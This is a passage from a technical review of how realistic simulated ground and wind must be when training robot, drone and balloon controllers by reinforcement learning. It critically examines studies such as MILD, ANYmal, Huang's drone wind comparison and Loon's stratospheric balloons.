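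The added forces can be wrong too. For a robot wading through water, Wan and colleagues use the standard drag formula, in which force is proportional to the area that the leg presents to the flow. They calculate that area as $2\pi rh$, where $r$ is the leg's radius and $h$ the submerged length. But $2\pi rh$ is the area of the cylinder's whole side, and the area facing the flow is only $2rh$. For a leg 10 centimetres thick, submerged to 30 centimetres and moving at 1 metre per second with a drag coefficient of 1, the correct area gives about 15 newtons and theirs gives about 47. They also multiply the force by a random factor, but its standard deviation of 10% is far too small to cover a threefold error.

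### A model of ground that gives way

*MILD* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more detailed ground model for two-legged robots. Earlier models spread the ground's force evenly under the foot, which is tolerable for a robot dog's small feet. But a humanoid's foot is a long plate that often lands heel first. The heel then sinks deeper than the toe and meets more resistance, which tilts the robot.

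The model therefore divides the footplate into 154 small elements, each about 2 centimetres across, and works out the force on each one separately. As an element sinks, it packs the grains beneath it into a cone that points downwards and moves with the foot. The flat part of the contact shrinks while the sides of the cone grow:

$$S_{\text{flat}}=\pi\left(R-\nu\,\frac{h-h_0}{\tan\alpha}\right)^2,\qquad S_{\text{cone}}=\frac{\pi R^2-S_{\text{flat}}}{\cos\alpha}$$

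Here $R$ is the element's radius, $h-h_0$ is how far it has sunk, $\alpha$ is the angle of the cone, and $\nu$ sets how quickly the cone forms. With a radius of 1 centimetre, an angle of 60 degrees and $\nu=1$, the flat area at the surface is 3.1 square centimetres and there is no cone. At a depth of 1 centimetre, the flat area is about 0.6 square centimetres and the area of the cone's sides is about 5.2.

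The model then calculates the upward force. The slow part is

$$F_g=\frac{k}{s}\int_{h_0}^{h}S_{\text{flat}}(z)\,dz+\sigma\int_{h_0}^{h}S_{\text{cone}}(z)\,dz$$

where $k$ is the ground's stiffness, $s$ is the area of the element and $\sigma$ sets how strongly the cone's sides resist. Both integrals grow with depth, so the ground pushes back harder the further the foot goes in. A fast foot meets more force again, because it has to set the packed grains moving. That extra force grows with the square of the foot's speed, so it barely matters in a slow step and can dominate in a stamp.

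For sideways motion, the model solves for the friction forces that would stop each element from sliding. It caps these forces at the friction coefficient times the upward force and constrains all 154 elements to move together as one stiff plate. It also adds a drag for ploughing through the ground, which grows with depth and with the distance the element has already slid.

Luo and colleagues trained a walking policy on this ground, varying the stiffness, friction and other settings, and ran it on a physical two-legged robot, the EngineAI SA01. The robot walked on a rigid floor, rubber tiles, three grades of foam, grass and sand. On each surface it completed ten cycles forwards and backwards at 1.2 metres per second without failing, and it lifted its feet higher on softer ground.

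They also trained controllers on rigid ground and on simpler soft-ground models, and tested them on the middle grade of foam. With those controllers, the robot did not lift its feet enough, and either drove its joints to the limit or lost balance. This is the most direct evidence that the ground model made the difference.

The comparison with two outside controllers is harder to interpret. Both had trained on rigid ground of varied shapes, and both walked on the hardware. At 1.2 metres per second, the *MILD* robot's cost of transport, which is power divided by the product of weight and speed, was 0.83, against 1.08 and 1.42 for the other two. The outside controllers also had different network designs, so the ground model may not explain the whole difference. In a simulated test of how closely each controller kept to the commanded speed, Luo and colleagues' controller did better than both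 at 0.9 and 1.2 metres per second, but one of the two was closer at 0.6.

### Why rigid training can be enough for mud

The strongest evidence against the need to simulate realistic ground is a robot that learned on rigid ground and then crossed mud, snow and rubble. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on hills made from Perlin noise, blocks of random height and staircases. The simulator generated new terrain for every episode but included no soft ground, loose objects or plants.

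The same policy, with no further tuning, ran on physical robots on mountain trails, in creeks and in a damp forest. It did not fall in the forest experiments, where an older controller often failed on loose branches, mud and thick vegetation. On average it walked at 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, against about 0.2 for the older controller on both. It moved through vegetation at 0.25 metres per second, but there was no usable measurement for the older one. It also controlled two robots in four one-hour missions without a failure in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition run by the American defence research agency.

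The policy received only the robot's own motion, joint positions and joint speeds, with a memory of the last two seconds. It had no cameras, so it could detect mud only through its effect on the legs. Lee and colleagues say they needed training terrain that would pose representative challenges, and they name two, feet that slip and feet that get trapped. The robot slipped on hills, some of which had very low friction, and caught its feet on the ledges of blocks it could not see. The simulator also pushed the robot's body with random forces.

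To find out what the policy had inferred, the team trained a separate network to estimate friction, ground height and outside forces from the policy's internal signals.

| What the robot met | What the internal signals showed | What training had contained |
|---|---|---|
| Wet whiteboard | Low friction, from the first slip until about two seconds after leaving the board | Random friction, down to 0.1 |
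| Step that caught a front foot | Higher ground ahead, with more uncertainty | Blocks up to 30 centimetres high |
| Dense vegetation | A force against the direction of travel | Random forces on the body |
| A load of 10 kg | A downward force | Random forces on the body |

The robot climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres while carrying 22.7% of its own weight, although its training had never included a load. Memory was part of the reason. Under a steady sideways push in simulation, a policy with two seconds of memory strayed 35.5% less than one that had only the latest reading, and policies with short memories failed more often when the hind legs reached a step.

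The team did not show such a reading for mud, but mud would plausibly feel like a mixture of these, since it lets a foot slide as it lands and holds the foot as it lifts. Lee and colleagues conclude that simulating the full variety of the physical world may not be necessary. Their results support this for a slow four-legged robot with small feet.

### Where the substitution should stop working

Training on rigid ground can prepare a policy for soft ground only if the soft ground produces sensations and forces like those in training. Trouble should be expected first at higher speeds. Lee and colleagues gave their policy a direction to walk in but no target speed, so it could slow down, and it walked at 0.45 metres per second on moss but only 0.25 in vegetation. Choi, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion on deformable terrain*, argue that simulation-trained policies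 still do not work on soft ground, "especially at high speed", because they do poorly outside their training data. One physical reason is that the force from grains set in motion by a foot grows with the square of the foot's speed, while friction on rigid ground has no similar dependence on speed.

Large feet are another likely limit. Low friction can imitate a sliding foot, but neither a slippery hill nor a random push closely resembles a long foot whose heel sinks further than its toe. This fits the failures on foam in the *MILD* experiments, where the robot had only two legs and so had less support from its other leg when one foot tilted.

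A robot that works by touch also gets no warning of some dangers. It learns about a hazard when it steps into it, which is soon enough for a wet board, but Lee and colleagues say their robot will walk off a cliff if commanded to. A thin crust over deep snow would be as bad, since the readings first differ from those on solid ground when the leg has already gone through.

Cameras help with the cliff but cause problems in grass and snow. A robot that plans its steps from depth images mistakes the top of the grass or snow for the ground, and training it to handle slipping does not correct a misplaced foothold. Lee and colleagues point out that terrain mapping with cameras or laser scanners fails in snow, water and dense vegetation, and suggest a policy that uses vision when it is available and relies on touch when it is not. The outdoor crossings filmed for *ViSiR-Parkour* were over benches,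 rocks and a picnic table, all of them hard, so they do not show how that camera-guided robot would do in long grass.

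## Choosing a wind model when wind is a disturbance

As with simulated ground, an engineer can model wind simply, as a constant push, or simulate the motion of the air in detail, which takes far more computation. For a drone that has to hover or follow a route, wind is a disturbance, a force that the policy has to cancel. (A balloon, by contrast, travels by choosing among winds.) *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (Huang, 2026) provides the most direct test of how much detail a drone needs. Huang trained policies on five wind models, ranging from still air to a detailed simulation of the air's motion, and tested every policy on all five.

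### Still air, steady wind and sine waves

Training in still air costs nothing and gives a baseline for the other models. A constant wind, with one speed and direction for the whole flight, is almost as cheap, and the policy only has to find one angle of lean and hold it. A common refinement makes the wind grow with height $z$ by a power law,

$$U(z)=U_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{z}{z_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

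where $U_{\text{ref}}$ is the speed at a reference height $z_{\text{ref}}$ and $\alpha$ is about 1/7 over open ground. A wind of 8 metres per second at 10 metres is then 10.3 at 60 metres. For a drone that climbs to 600 metres, *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* drew $\alpha$ from 0.08 to 0.15 and also turned the wind by 5 degrees for every 100 metres of height. Some tools leave the refinement off. In the simulator that the drone maker Parrot describes in *About simulated wind*, the mean wind ignores height and terrain roughness unless the user switches them on.

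The cheapest way to make wind vary in time is a sine wave, $A\sin(\omega t+\phi)$. Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, a widely used practice task in which a small craft lands on a pad, adds two of them:

$$\tanh\big(\sin(2k(t+C))+\sin(\pi k(t+C))\big),\qquad k=0.01$$

The program multiplies this by a chosen maximum force. Only $C$ is random. It sets the starting point on the curve, so every episode uses a stretch of the same curve, just as every episode on a fixed map with random starting positions uses the same terrain.

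*WAND* (2026), a system for flying drones through obstacles in wind, trained its policy on a richer mixture of winds, made up of constant winds, gusts, and sums of eight sine waves with random strengths, directions and frequencies. Wind speeds reached up to 15 metres per second. The policy flew on a physical drone without further training, although the team adjusted its onboard wind estimator using real flights. The sine waves took between 4 and 13 seconds per cycle, so any faster change in the wind had to come from the gusts.

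### A single gust

Aircraft engineers usually describe one gust as a "1-cosine" pulse:

$$w(s)=\frac{w_m}{2}\left[1-\cos\left(\frac{2\pi s}{d}\right)\right],\qquad 0\le s\le d$$

Here $w$ is the extra wind speed, $w_m$ its peak, $d$ the length of the gust and $s$ the distance into it. An airliner flies through the gust, while the wind carries the gust past a hovering drone.

The 2.59 kg drone from the hills leans about three degrees to hover in a steady wind of 8 metres per second. A gust 20 metres long with a peak of 6 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds to pass. A quarter of the way through, the gust adds 3 × (1 − cos 90°) = 3 metres per second to the wind. Halfway through, it adds 6, which brings the total to 14 and triples the push on the drone from about 1.5 newtons to 4.5. Holding position would then take a lean of ten degrees. If the policy keeps its three-degree lean throughout, the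 drone is about a metre and a half downwind when the gust ends and still moving at more than a metre per second.

A gust of the same strength but only 5 metres long would move the drone about 10 centimetres. One 50 metres long would push it much further, but it lasts six seconds, which gives the policy time to respond. The worst gust length therefore depends on how quickly the policy reacts, so engineers have to search for it. *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, calls for testing gusts that reach their peak over distances of 9 to 107 metres, usually with 10 to 20 distances in that range. Its reference speeds represent gusts that an aircraft meets once in 70,000 flight hours. An engineer who draws gust strengths from an arbitrary range can't tell from that range how often the drone would meet them.

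Two gust shapes go by the same name. Huang uses the full pulse above and cites an American military specification, MIL-F-8785C, for it. In MathWorks' *Discrete Wind Gust Model*, a software implementation of the same specification, the wind rises along a 1-cosine curve over the gust length and then stays at its peak. The American rule for large aircraft, in eCFR's *Gust and turbulence loads*, covers both the rise and the fall. The difference matters for training because the policy can return to its old lean after a pulse but has to find a new one after a lasting rise.

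### Turbulence

Real wind fluctuates all the time. A turbulence model describes the fluctuations by their standard deviation $\sigma$ and by a *length scale* $L$, which is roughly the size of the largest eddies. For heights below about 600 metres, the military specification gives formulas for both, which Cole and Wickenheiser (2019), in *Spatio-Temporal Wind Modeling for UAV Simulations*, set out for small drones:

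$$\sigma_w=0.1\,u_{20},\qquad \sigma_u=\frac{\sigma_w}{(0.177+0.000823z)^{0.4}},\qquad L_u=\frac{z}{(0.177+0.000823z)^{1.2}}$$

The subscript $u$ marks fluctuations along the wind and $w$ vertical ones, $u_{20}$ is the mean wind at 20 feet, and $z$ is the height in feet. If $u_{20}$ is 8 metres per second and the drone is at 10 metres (32.8 feet), the term in brackets is 0.204. The standard deviation is then 0.8 metres per second for the vertical fluctuations and 1.5 metres per second for those along the wind, where the turbulence intensity is about 19%. The length scale is 221 feet, or 67 metres.

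The Dryden model turns these numbers into a wind by smoothing random noise. Along the wind, and with time steps of length $\Delta t$, the smoothing comes down to one line:

$$u_{k+1}=a\,u_k+\sigma_u\sqrt{1-a^2}\;\xi_k,\qquad a=e^{-V\Delta t/L_u}$$

Here $u_k$ is the departure from the mean wind at step $k$, $\xi_k$ is a random number drawn at each step with a standard deviation of 1, and $V$ is the speed of the air past the drone. With steps of a tenth of a second, $a$ is 0.988, so at each step the wind keeps 98.8% of its departure from the mean and a random change of about 0.23 metres per second is added. A spell of strong wind therefore lasts several seconds.

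Plain white noise, which some studies use, lacks this persistence. If a simulator draws a new wind every tenth of a second with the same standard deviation of 1.5, the 80 pushes in eight seconds mostly cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of only 0.17. The drone therefore hardly moves, which makes the policy look better than it is.

The von Kármán model differs from Dryden's in its *spectrum*, which gives the share of the variation at each frequency:

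$$\Phi_u(\Omega)=\frac{2L_u\sigma_u^2}{\pi}\,\big(1+q^2\big)^{-5/6},\qquad q=1.339\,\Omega L_u$$

where $\Omega$ is frequency measured per metre of air. The two models nearly agree on slow changes. In the example, von Kármán turbulence has almost three times as much power as Dryden turbulence at 2 cycles per second. It also matches measured turbulence better, but no simple filter reproduces it exactly, so Huang built it by adding up many sine waves. Both models run easily during training. Cole and Wickenheiser cite measurements from a small drone and from a wind gauge on a vehicle that agree well with the models at low altitude, apart from somewhat stronger slow fluctuations in the real wind.

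A drone can break the assumptions behind these models. They treat turbulence as a frozen pattern that the aircraft flies through, and MathWorks' *Dryden Wind Turbulence Model (Discrete)* limits this assumption to winds that are small compared with the aircraft's ground speed. A hovering drone has no ground speed, so simulations instead use the speed at which the wind carries the pattern past it, which is reasonable while the fluctuations are small compared with the mean wind speed. The same page lists terrain roughness and wind shear, the change of wind with height, among the effects the model omits.

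The models also make strong gusts very rare, because they draw fluctuations from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation. The 6-metre-per-second gust above is four standard deviations in the worked example, so simulated turbulence would exceed it for only about a tenth of a second per hour. For this reason the FAA requires tests with both single gusts, for extreme events, and continuous turbulence, for long encounters. Cole and Wickenheiser warn that a controller robust to one may not be robust to the other, and that the force of a gust may exceed the force the drone can apply.

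### Vortices, gust fronts and computed air

One remedy is to add organised structures to the turbulence. Huang uses spinning columns of air, for which the speed at distance $r$ from the centre is

$$v(r)=\frac{\Gamma}{2\pi r}\left[1-e^{-r^2/r_c^2}\right]$$

where $\Gamma$ is the strength of the spin and $r_c$ the radius of the core. With a core radius of 1 metre and $\Gamma$ of 20 square metres per second, the air moves at 2 metres per second one metre from the centre, in opposite directions on opposite sides. If the wind carries the core straight over a drone at 8 metres per second, the wind on the drone changes by 4 metres per second within a quarter of a second.

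Huang also adds gust fronts, where the wind changes by $\Delta U$ across a moving boundary of thickness $\delta$:

$$w(x,t)=\frac{\Delta U}{2}\left[1+\tanh\left(\frac{x-s_0-U_f t}{\delta}\right)\right]$$

The boundary starts at $s_0$ and moves at speed $U_f$. With these signs, the extra wind lies ahead of the boundary, so the wind drops suddenly when the boundary reaches a waiting drone. A negative $\Delta U$ gives a sudden rise instead. Both structures take almost no computation. Their weakness is that someone has to choose their number, strength and size.

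Large-eddy simulation removes that choice by solving the equations of airflow on a grid. It computes the larger eddies directly and represents the ones smaller than a grid cell as extra viscosity:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+u\cdot\nabla u=-\frac{\nabla p}{\rho}+\nabla\cdot\big[2(\nu+\nu_t)S\big],\qquad \nu_t=(C_s\Delta)^2|S|$$

Here $u$ is the air velocity, $p$ the pressure, $\rho$ the density, $\nu$ the ordinary viscosity of air, $S$ the rate at which the flow is stretched and sheared, $\Delta$ the cell size and $C_s$ a constant, 0.16 in this case.

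In 2019 Cole and Wickenheiser ruled out such methods because they needed too much computation for a personal computer. Huang simulated 550 seconds of wind in about 1.2 hours on a single consumer graphics card, using a grid of 8.4 million cells, each 0.78 metres wide, to cover a block of air 200 metres square and 100 metres high. The first 300-second recording was too short, since the strength of the turbulence differed by up to 40% between its two halves. A longer run on an ordinary processor took about 20 hours, gave a 600-second recording, and cut the difference at flying height to about 5%.

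Even this wind is incomplete. It blows over flat ground, so it lacks the sheltered air and rough wakes that hills create. Eddies near the ground are roughly as large as their height above it, so the grid captures few of them at the 1-metre height where the drones hovered. Huang saved the wind every half second and interpolated between the saved moments, which blurs small eddies further because the wind carries them several grid cells between saves. There is also only one ten-minute recording. Training on the heavier drone lasted a million steps at 30 steps per second, about nine hours of flight, so the policies went through the recording about 55 times, at varying strengths and from varying starting points.

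### Five winds and a hovering drone

Huang trained policies in still air, single gusts, turbulence, turbulence with added vortices and fronts, and the computed wind. The simulator came from *Learning to Fly* (Panerati, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), and the main drone was a simulated 0.83 kg racer that had to hover at a height of 1 metre. Huang used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each policy set the four motor speeds directly and received no wind reading.

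Training used five different seeds for each wind, which produced 25 policies. Every policy flew ten episodes in each test wind, so each pairing of training and test wind has 50 flights. A flight counted as a crash if the drone hit the ground, tilted more than 60 degrees or left its permitted space. The table gives crashes per 50 flights in test winds with a nominal speed of 8 metres per second.

| Trained in | Still air | Gusts | Turbulence | Vortices | Computed wind | All 250 flights |
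|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still air | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Gusts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Turbulence | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| Vortices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Computed wind | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The position error, a root-mean-square distance from the target, stayed between 0.29 and 0.33 metres in all 25 pairings of training and test wind. Policies did no better in the wind they had trained in than in the others. Those trained in still air had the same average error, 0.31 metres, in every test wind.

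The test could not distinguish between policies trained with gusts, vortices and computed wind. Huang concludes that gust training, which takes the least computation of the four winds, ranked first in every test column. But policies trained with vortices crashed less often than gust-trained ones in three of the five columns, tied in one, and had the fewest crashes overall. The margin in each of those three columns is a single crash in 50 flights, which is too small to show that vortex training is better. Even a policy that never crashed in 50 flights could have a true crash rate of up to about 6%.

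The evidence that turbulence training is worse than gust training is also weak. Turbulence training had 22 crashes and gust training had 4, but the 250 flights in each row come from only five policies. One bad policy that crashed in 44% of its 50 flights would account for all 22 crashes, and the published table does not separate the seeds. A ranking that repeats across columns adds little evidence, because each row's five policies flew in every column.

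Huang also flew two classical controllers, which follow fixed formulas and need no training. One, a PID controller, makes corrections based on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. It crashed about 0.2 seconds into every windy test because its settings came from a 27-gram drone and did not suit one thirty times heavier. Huang acknowledges that the failure reflects poor tuning, so it is not evidence that learned policies are better.

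The other is a geometric controller, which calculates the force it needs as

$$F=-k_x e_x-k_v e_v+mg\,\hat e_3$$

where $e_x$ and $e_v$ are the errors in position and velocity, $k_x$ and $k_v$ are fixed settings, and the last term holds up the drone's weight. It then tilts the drone so that the rotors push in that direction. With settings tuned once for the racer in still air, it never crashed. Its position error in wind was 0.14 to 0.16 metres, about half that of the learned policies.

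### Control authority

Huang's paper attributes this to control authority, the force the drone can apply compared with the force of the wind. A second round of tests on the 27-gram drone supports this explanation and gave very different results. In turbulence at 8 metres per second, between 36% and 58% of flights crashed, depending on the training wind. The wind speed at which half the flights crashed ranged from 7.4 to 8.9 metres per second for the learned policies.

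Huang estimates that a wind of 8 metres per second accelerates the light drone at about 8 metres per second squared and the racer at about 0.5. A drone can resist the wind only with the thrust it doesn't need to hold itself up. If its maximum thrust is $n$ times its weight, the largest sideways acceleration it can produce without losing height is $g\sqrt{n^2-1}$, where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. Dividing the wind's acceleration by this limit gives the share of each drone's capacity that the wind uses.

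| | 27 g drone | 0.83 kg racer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum thrust, as a multiple of weight | 2.25 | 4.17 |
| Largest sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 19.8 | 39.7 |
| Acceleration from the wind (m/s²) | 8 | 0.5 |
| Share of capacity used | 40% | 1% |
| Lean needed to hold position | 39° | 3° |

Wind structure should matter little to a racer that needs one per cent of its capacity to cancel the wind. Consistent with this, none of the learned policies reached the racer's maximum thrust in 6,750 test flights, even at 12 metres per second.

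The wind accelerations are rough estimates. Huang gives both drones the same drag coefficient, and Panerati and colleagues took their coefficients from experiments on the small drone. The racer's frame and propellers are larger, so its true drag may be higher. The mass ratio of about 31 is consistent with the sixteenfold difference between 8 and 0.5 only if the racer's rotors spin about twice as fast in total. But the argument for the racer holds despite a large error, because the racer would use only about 6% of its capacity even if the wind accelerated it five times as hard.

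The drag law is a more serious concern, because drag in this simulator is proportional to wind speed, whereas drag on the drone in the hills grows with the square of wind speed. A gust that raises the wind from 8 to 12 metres per second increases the force by half under the linear law and more than doubles it under the quadratic law. Gusts are therefore gentler in the simulator than they would be on a drone whose body causes most of the drag.

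On the light drone, in turbulence at 8 metres per second, policies trained without wind crashed least often (36%) and those trained with vortices crashed most often (58%). Huang writes that gust training also ranked best on this drone, but it did not have the lowest crash rate in this condition. If each figure again comes from 50 flights by five policies, the gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Policies trained in wind may have crashed more because the drone could barely survive that wind, which would have given them many hopeless episodes and little to learn from. The study offers no clear evidence that training in any kind of wind reduced crashes on this drone, the one for which wind matters most.

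Every controller failed on the light drone in wind of 12 metres per second, and Huang attributes this to the drone's top speed of 8.3 metres per second. By the table's figures, though, the drone has more than enough thrust to hold its position in that wind by tilting 51 degrees. That is nine degrees short of the 60-degree tilt that the study counts as a crash, so the limit may have caused some of the failures.

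### What the hovering test could miss

The results on the racer may be flat either because the wind model made no difference or because the test was too coarse to detect one. The position error covers the whole flight, including the climb to hovering height. In one of the vortex tests, the gust-trained policy was on average about 0.1 metres to the side of its target, while its position error was 0.29. The error averages squared distances, so sideways drift made up only about an eighth of it. A wind that made the policy drift 50% farther would have raised the error from 0.29 to roughly 0.31, which is within the scatter between runs.

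The learned policies were also imprecise. Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, trained hovering policies with the same learning method in software built on the same simulator. Once settled, their policies were within about 2% of the target, or about 2 centimetres after a one-metre move. The two results are not directly comparable, because those policies trained for six million steps instead of one million and flew the small drone without wind, but they show that a learned policy can hover much closer to its target than 0.3 metres. A more precise policy, scored only after it has settled, would make small effects of the wind easier to detect.

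The program also removes much of the difference between one wind and another by applying a single wind value at the drone's centre of mass, so every rotor gets the same air. In the vortex described earlier, the wind near the centre differs by about 0.7 metres per second across the racer's 22-centimetre width, which would tend to twist a real drone. The standard turbulence models that Cole and Wickenheiser describe include separate terms for this twisting. Without the twisting, a drone that stays in one place experiences a vortex only as a rise and fall in the wind at one point, as it would other varying winds.

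The five winds also differed in strength. Huang matched them to a wind of 8 metres per second with a turbulence intensity of 10%, and the computed wind meets both figures at a height of 10 metres. At about 1 metre, where the drone hovered, the computed wind has a mean speed of 5.1 metres per second and a turbulence intensity of 23%, so it was slower but fluctuated more. These differences in strength may have cancelled the effects of differences in structure. The paper also gives the range of training winds as 0 to 8 metres per second in one place and 0 to 12 in another. If the first is right, the racer's survival at 12 is more impressive because that wind was outside its training range.

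These results all come from simulation. Huang argues that, for drones with plenty of thrust, the remaining gap to reality comes from the motors and sensors, not the wind. The study only compared simulated winds with each other, so it cannot show how large the motor and sensor errors are. The paper proposes real flights in stages, first indoors with motion tracking, then in front of a bank of fans, and finally outdoors.

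For the drone in the hills, a wind of 8 metres per second causes an acceleration of about 0.6 metres per second squared, close to the racer's 0.5. Its designers could reasonably expect the choice of training wind to have little effect on whether it stays in the air while hovering. That expectation does not extend to clearing a ridge, because the single gust worked out above moved the drone a metre and a half. A policy that passes within two metres of the rock needs a test that exposes it to such gusts while moving and measures its clearance.

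## When the agent depends on the wind: balloons and wind farms

A hovering drone uses thrust to cancel the wind, so an error in the simulated wind mostly changes how far the drone has to lean. A high-altitude balloon has no thrust. It travels by rising or sinking into air that is moving the right way, so if the simulated wind at some height is wrong, the policy learns the wrong effect for one of its actions. Wind farms have a similar problem because each turbine leaves a stream of slower air behind it. A policy that steers these streams away from other turbines needs a simulator that puts them in the right place.

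### Steering by changing height

The documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a public simulator, describes how such a balloon changes height. The balloon sinks when a pump pushes outside air into it, making it heavier, and rises when it lets the air out. Pumping takes a lot of power, while releasing air takes almost none. Solar panels charge the battery by day, but at night the balloon has to ration its descents. Its usual task is *station-keeping*, which means staying within a horizontal distance of 50 kilometres from a point on the ground.

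Suppose the wind in a simulator blows east at 5 metres per second at a height of 17 kilometres, and west at 4 metres per second at 18 kilometres. A balloon that starts directly over its station would drift out of range in 2.8 hours if it stayed at the lower height. By switching between the two heights, it can stay in range for as long as the winds last.

If the real wind at the upper height differs from the simulated one by 5 metres per second, so that it blows towards the east at 1 metre per second, the balloon can't return at either height. At best, it can stay in the slower wind and drift out of range after about 14 hours, spending 29% of a two-day flight in range instead of 100%. A wind error of the same size made the drone in the first example lean five degrees instead of one.

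The size of a wind error matters less to a balloon than whether it changes which heights are useful. An error of 5 metres per second in a wind of 20 metres per second might make little difference to the choice of height, while an error of 2 metres per second in a light wind could reverse the simulated wind's direction.

### Loon's balloons over the Pacific

Loon, a sister company of Google, flew balloons of this kind to provide internet access until it closed in 2021. Working with Google's AI researchers, it replaced its hand-designed navigation system with a learned policy. Candido (2020), then Loon's chief technology officer, gives the company's account in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

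Loon trained the policy on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. It used a form of Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward after each possible action (rising, sinking or doing nothing) and picks the action with the best estimate. Loon's version estimated the whole spread of possible rewards instead of only the average. A separate safety layer could limit the learned network's actions.

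The simulated winds started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a weather model with historical observations. Few instruments measure the wind at the heights where these balloons fly, so the record has large gaps. In *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, a commentary on the 2020 *Nature* paper by Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, Osprey explains that the team filled the gaps by adding random noise that represented the range of winds that could plausibly have occurred.

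Without the noise, the forecast available to the policy could match the wind that moved the simulated balloon exactly. Training would then not reward the policy for checking the forecast against the wind it measured, or for staying well inside the 50-kilometre circle in case the forecast was wrong. The noise makes both behaviours useful, provided the simulated errors resemble real ones.

Loon first tested a learned policy above Peru in July 2019. The policy controlled one balloon, while StationSeeker, the hand-designed controller, controlled another nearby. Candido reports that the learned policy kept its balloon closer to the target throughout, but he acknowledges that one pair of balloons is weak evidence.

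The larger test lasted 39 days over the equatorial Pacific, where a later version of the policy, Perciatelli44, steered a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours. AI Business, quoting the *Nature* paper, reports that the learned policy kept balloons within 50 kilometres of the station 55.1% of the time, compared with 40.5% for StationSeeker, a difference of about three and a half hours a day. The learned policy also used less power. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the station, fly past it and turn back, while the learned policy often drifted slowly inside the circle.

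Candido says Loon chose a site where StationSeeker was known to do superbly. This makes the comparison more convincing, because the conditions favoured the old controller, but it also makes 55.1% a poor estimate of how the policy would do elsewhere. The flight hours amount to about 125 balloon-days, but they came from one place over 39 days, so the balloons met much of the same weather. The comparison also can't show how much the noise helped, because it was with StationSeeker and not with a policy trained on winds without noise.

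Osprey gives a physical reason to expect lower scores in other places. Station-keeping needs winds that blow in different directions at heights the balloon can reach. Near the equator, bands of opposing wind slowly descend through the stratosphere and change direction about every 14 months, but even there the right conditions last only for months at a time. Elsewhere, such variety is less reliable and generally lies outside the heights that one balloon can reach. During Loon's campaign, large disturbances from higher latitudes also entered the tropical stratosphere, and according to Osprey they probably helped.

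In poorer winds, both the learned policy's score and its advantage over StationSeeker could shrink. If no height has wind that would carry the balloon back to the station, no controller can return it, and the two differ only in how slowly they let it drift away. After the Pacific test, Loon moved the learned policy into normal operation, and *How to Drive a Balloon* reports that it steered the fleet over Kenya, where Loon had its first commercial service.

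### How wrong the wind records are

Unsteered balloons offer a direct check on ERA5, a common source of training winds. They move almost exactly with the air, so their satellite positions give the wind speed to within about 0.1 metres per second. Cadiou, Plougonven and colleagues (2026), in *Strateole 2 balloons reveal persistent errors in reanalyzed winds and trajectory calculations*, compared ERA5 with 25 such balloons that flew at 18 to 21 kilometres in the tropics between 2019 and 2022.

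| | East–west wind | North–south wind |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of ERA5 (m/s) | −2.09 | −0.04 |
| Standard deviation of the error (m/s) | 3.76 | 3.24 |
| Correlation with the measured wind | 0.87 | 0.72 |

The negative average means that ERA5 underestimates eastward winds. Suppose the westward wind of 4 metres per second that the balloon relies on is an ERA5 estimate, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with the spread in the table. The real wind would then blow towards the east about one time in seven, or about three times in ten if the average error also applies.

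The average error probably overstates the problem for a balloon that holds its station. Cadiou and colleagues attribute part of the error to balloons drifting with the air. Some large waves in the tropical atmosphere travel eastward, and a drifting balloon spends longer in the part of the wave where the wind blows eastward because it moves along with it. ERA5 underestimates these waves, and this uneven sampling exaggerates the shortfall. The researchers estimate that the effect accounts for at least slightly more than 1 metre per second, or about half of the average error.

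They also calculated where each balloon would have gone if ERA5's winds had been right, starting a new calculation from its real position every three hours. After 24 hours, half of the calculated positions were more than 260 kilometres from the real one, over five times the 50-kilometre radius of Loon's target circle, and a tenth were more than 600 kilometres away.

Such distances are possible because the errors last. An east–west error of 3.76 metres per second lasting all day would move a balloon 325 kilometres off course. If the error changed at random every hour, most of it would cancel, and the typical drift would be about 66 kilometres. In the measurements, a large east–west error at the start of the day was a good predictor of a large position error at the end, while north–south errors changed faster. Noise added to training winds therefore has to last for a similar time. Noise that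 is independent at each step averages out, like the white-noise wind that barely moved a hovering drone, and the policy trains on forecasts that are wrong from minute to minute but right on average over the day.

A policy can also correct for a persistent error. A balloon measures the real wind at its own height, and if the forecast is wrong there now, it will probably still be wrong in the same direction several hours later.

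The north–south errors have a pattern that random noise does not reproduce. On average, they were about half the size of the measured wind and in the opposite direction, so a real north–south wind of 6 metres per second appears in ERA5 as roughly 3. Cadiou and colleagues attribute this to waves that ERA5 represents too weakly. Osprey suggests that a skilful controller could use such waves to return a balloon to its station. If so, training winds taken directly from ERA5 would leave out some of these opportunities, and the policy might never learn to use them.

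ERA5's errors seem smaller further from the equator. Beyond about 7 degrees north or south, the 24-hour position errors were mostly below 200 kilometres, although few balloons flew there. So the area near the equator, which has the most useful winds for station-keeping, appears to have the least accurate wind data. A policy that steers a balloon away from the equator might get better forecasts but have fewer winds to bring it back.

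### Scores in the Balloon Learning Environment

Google released a public version of the balloon problem after Loon had closed. Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, explain that it avoids shipping huge amounts of weather data by generating its winds. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses examples into a few numbers and rebuilds them, learned from past winds. Feeding it new random numbers produces new wind fields with similar characteristics. These serve as the forecast. The wind that moves the balloon is

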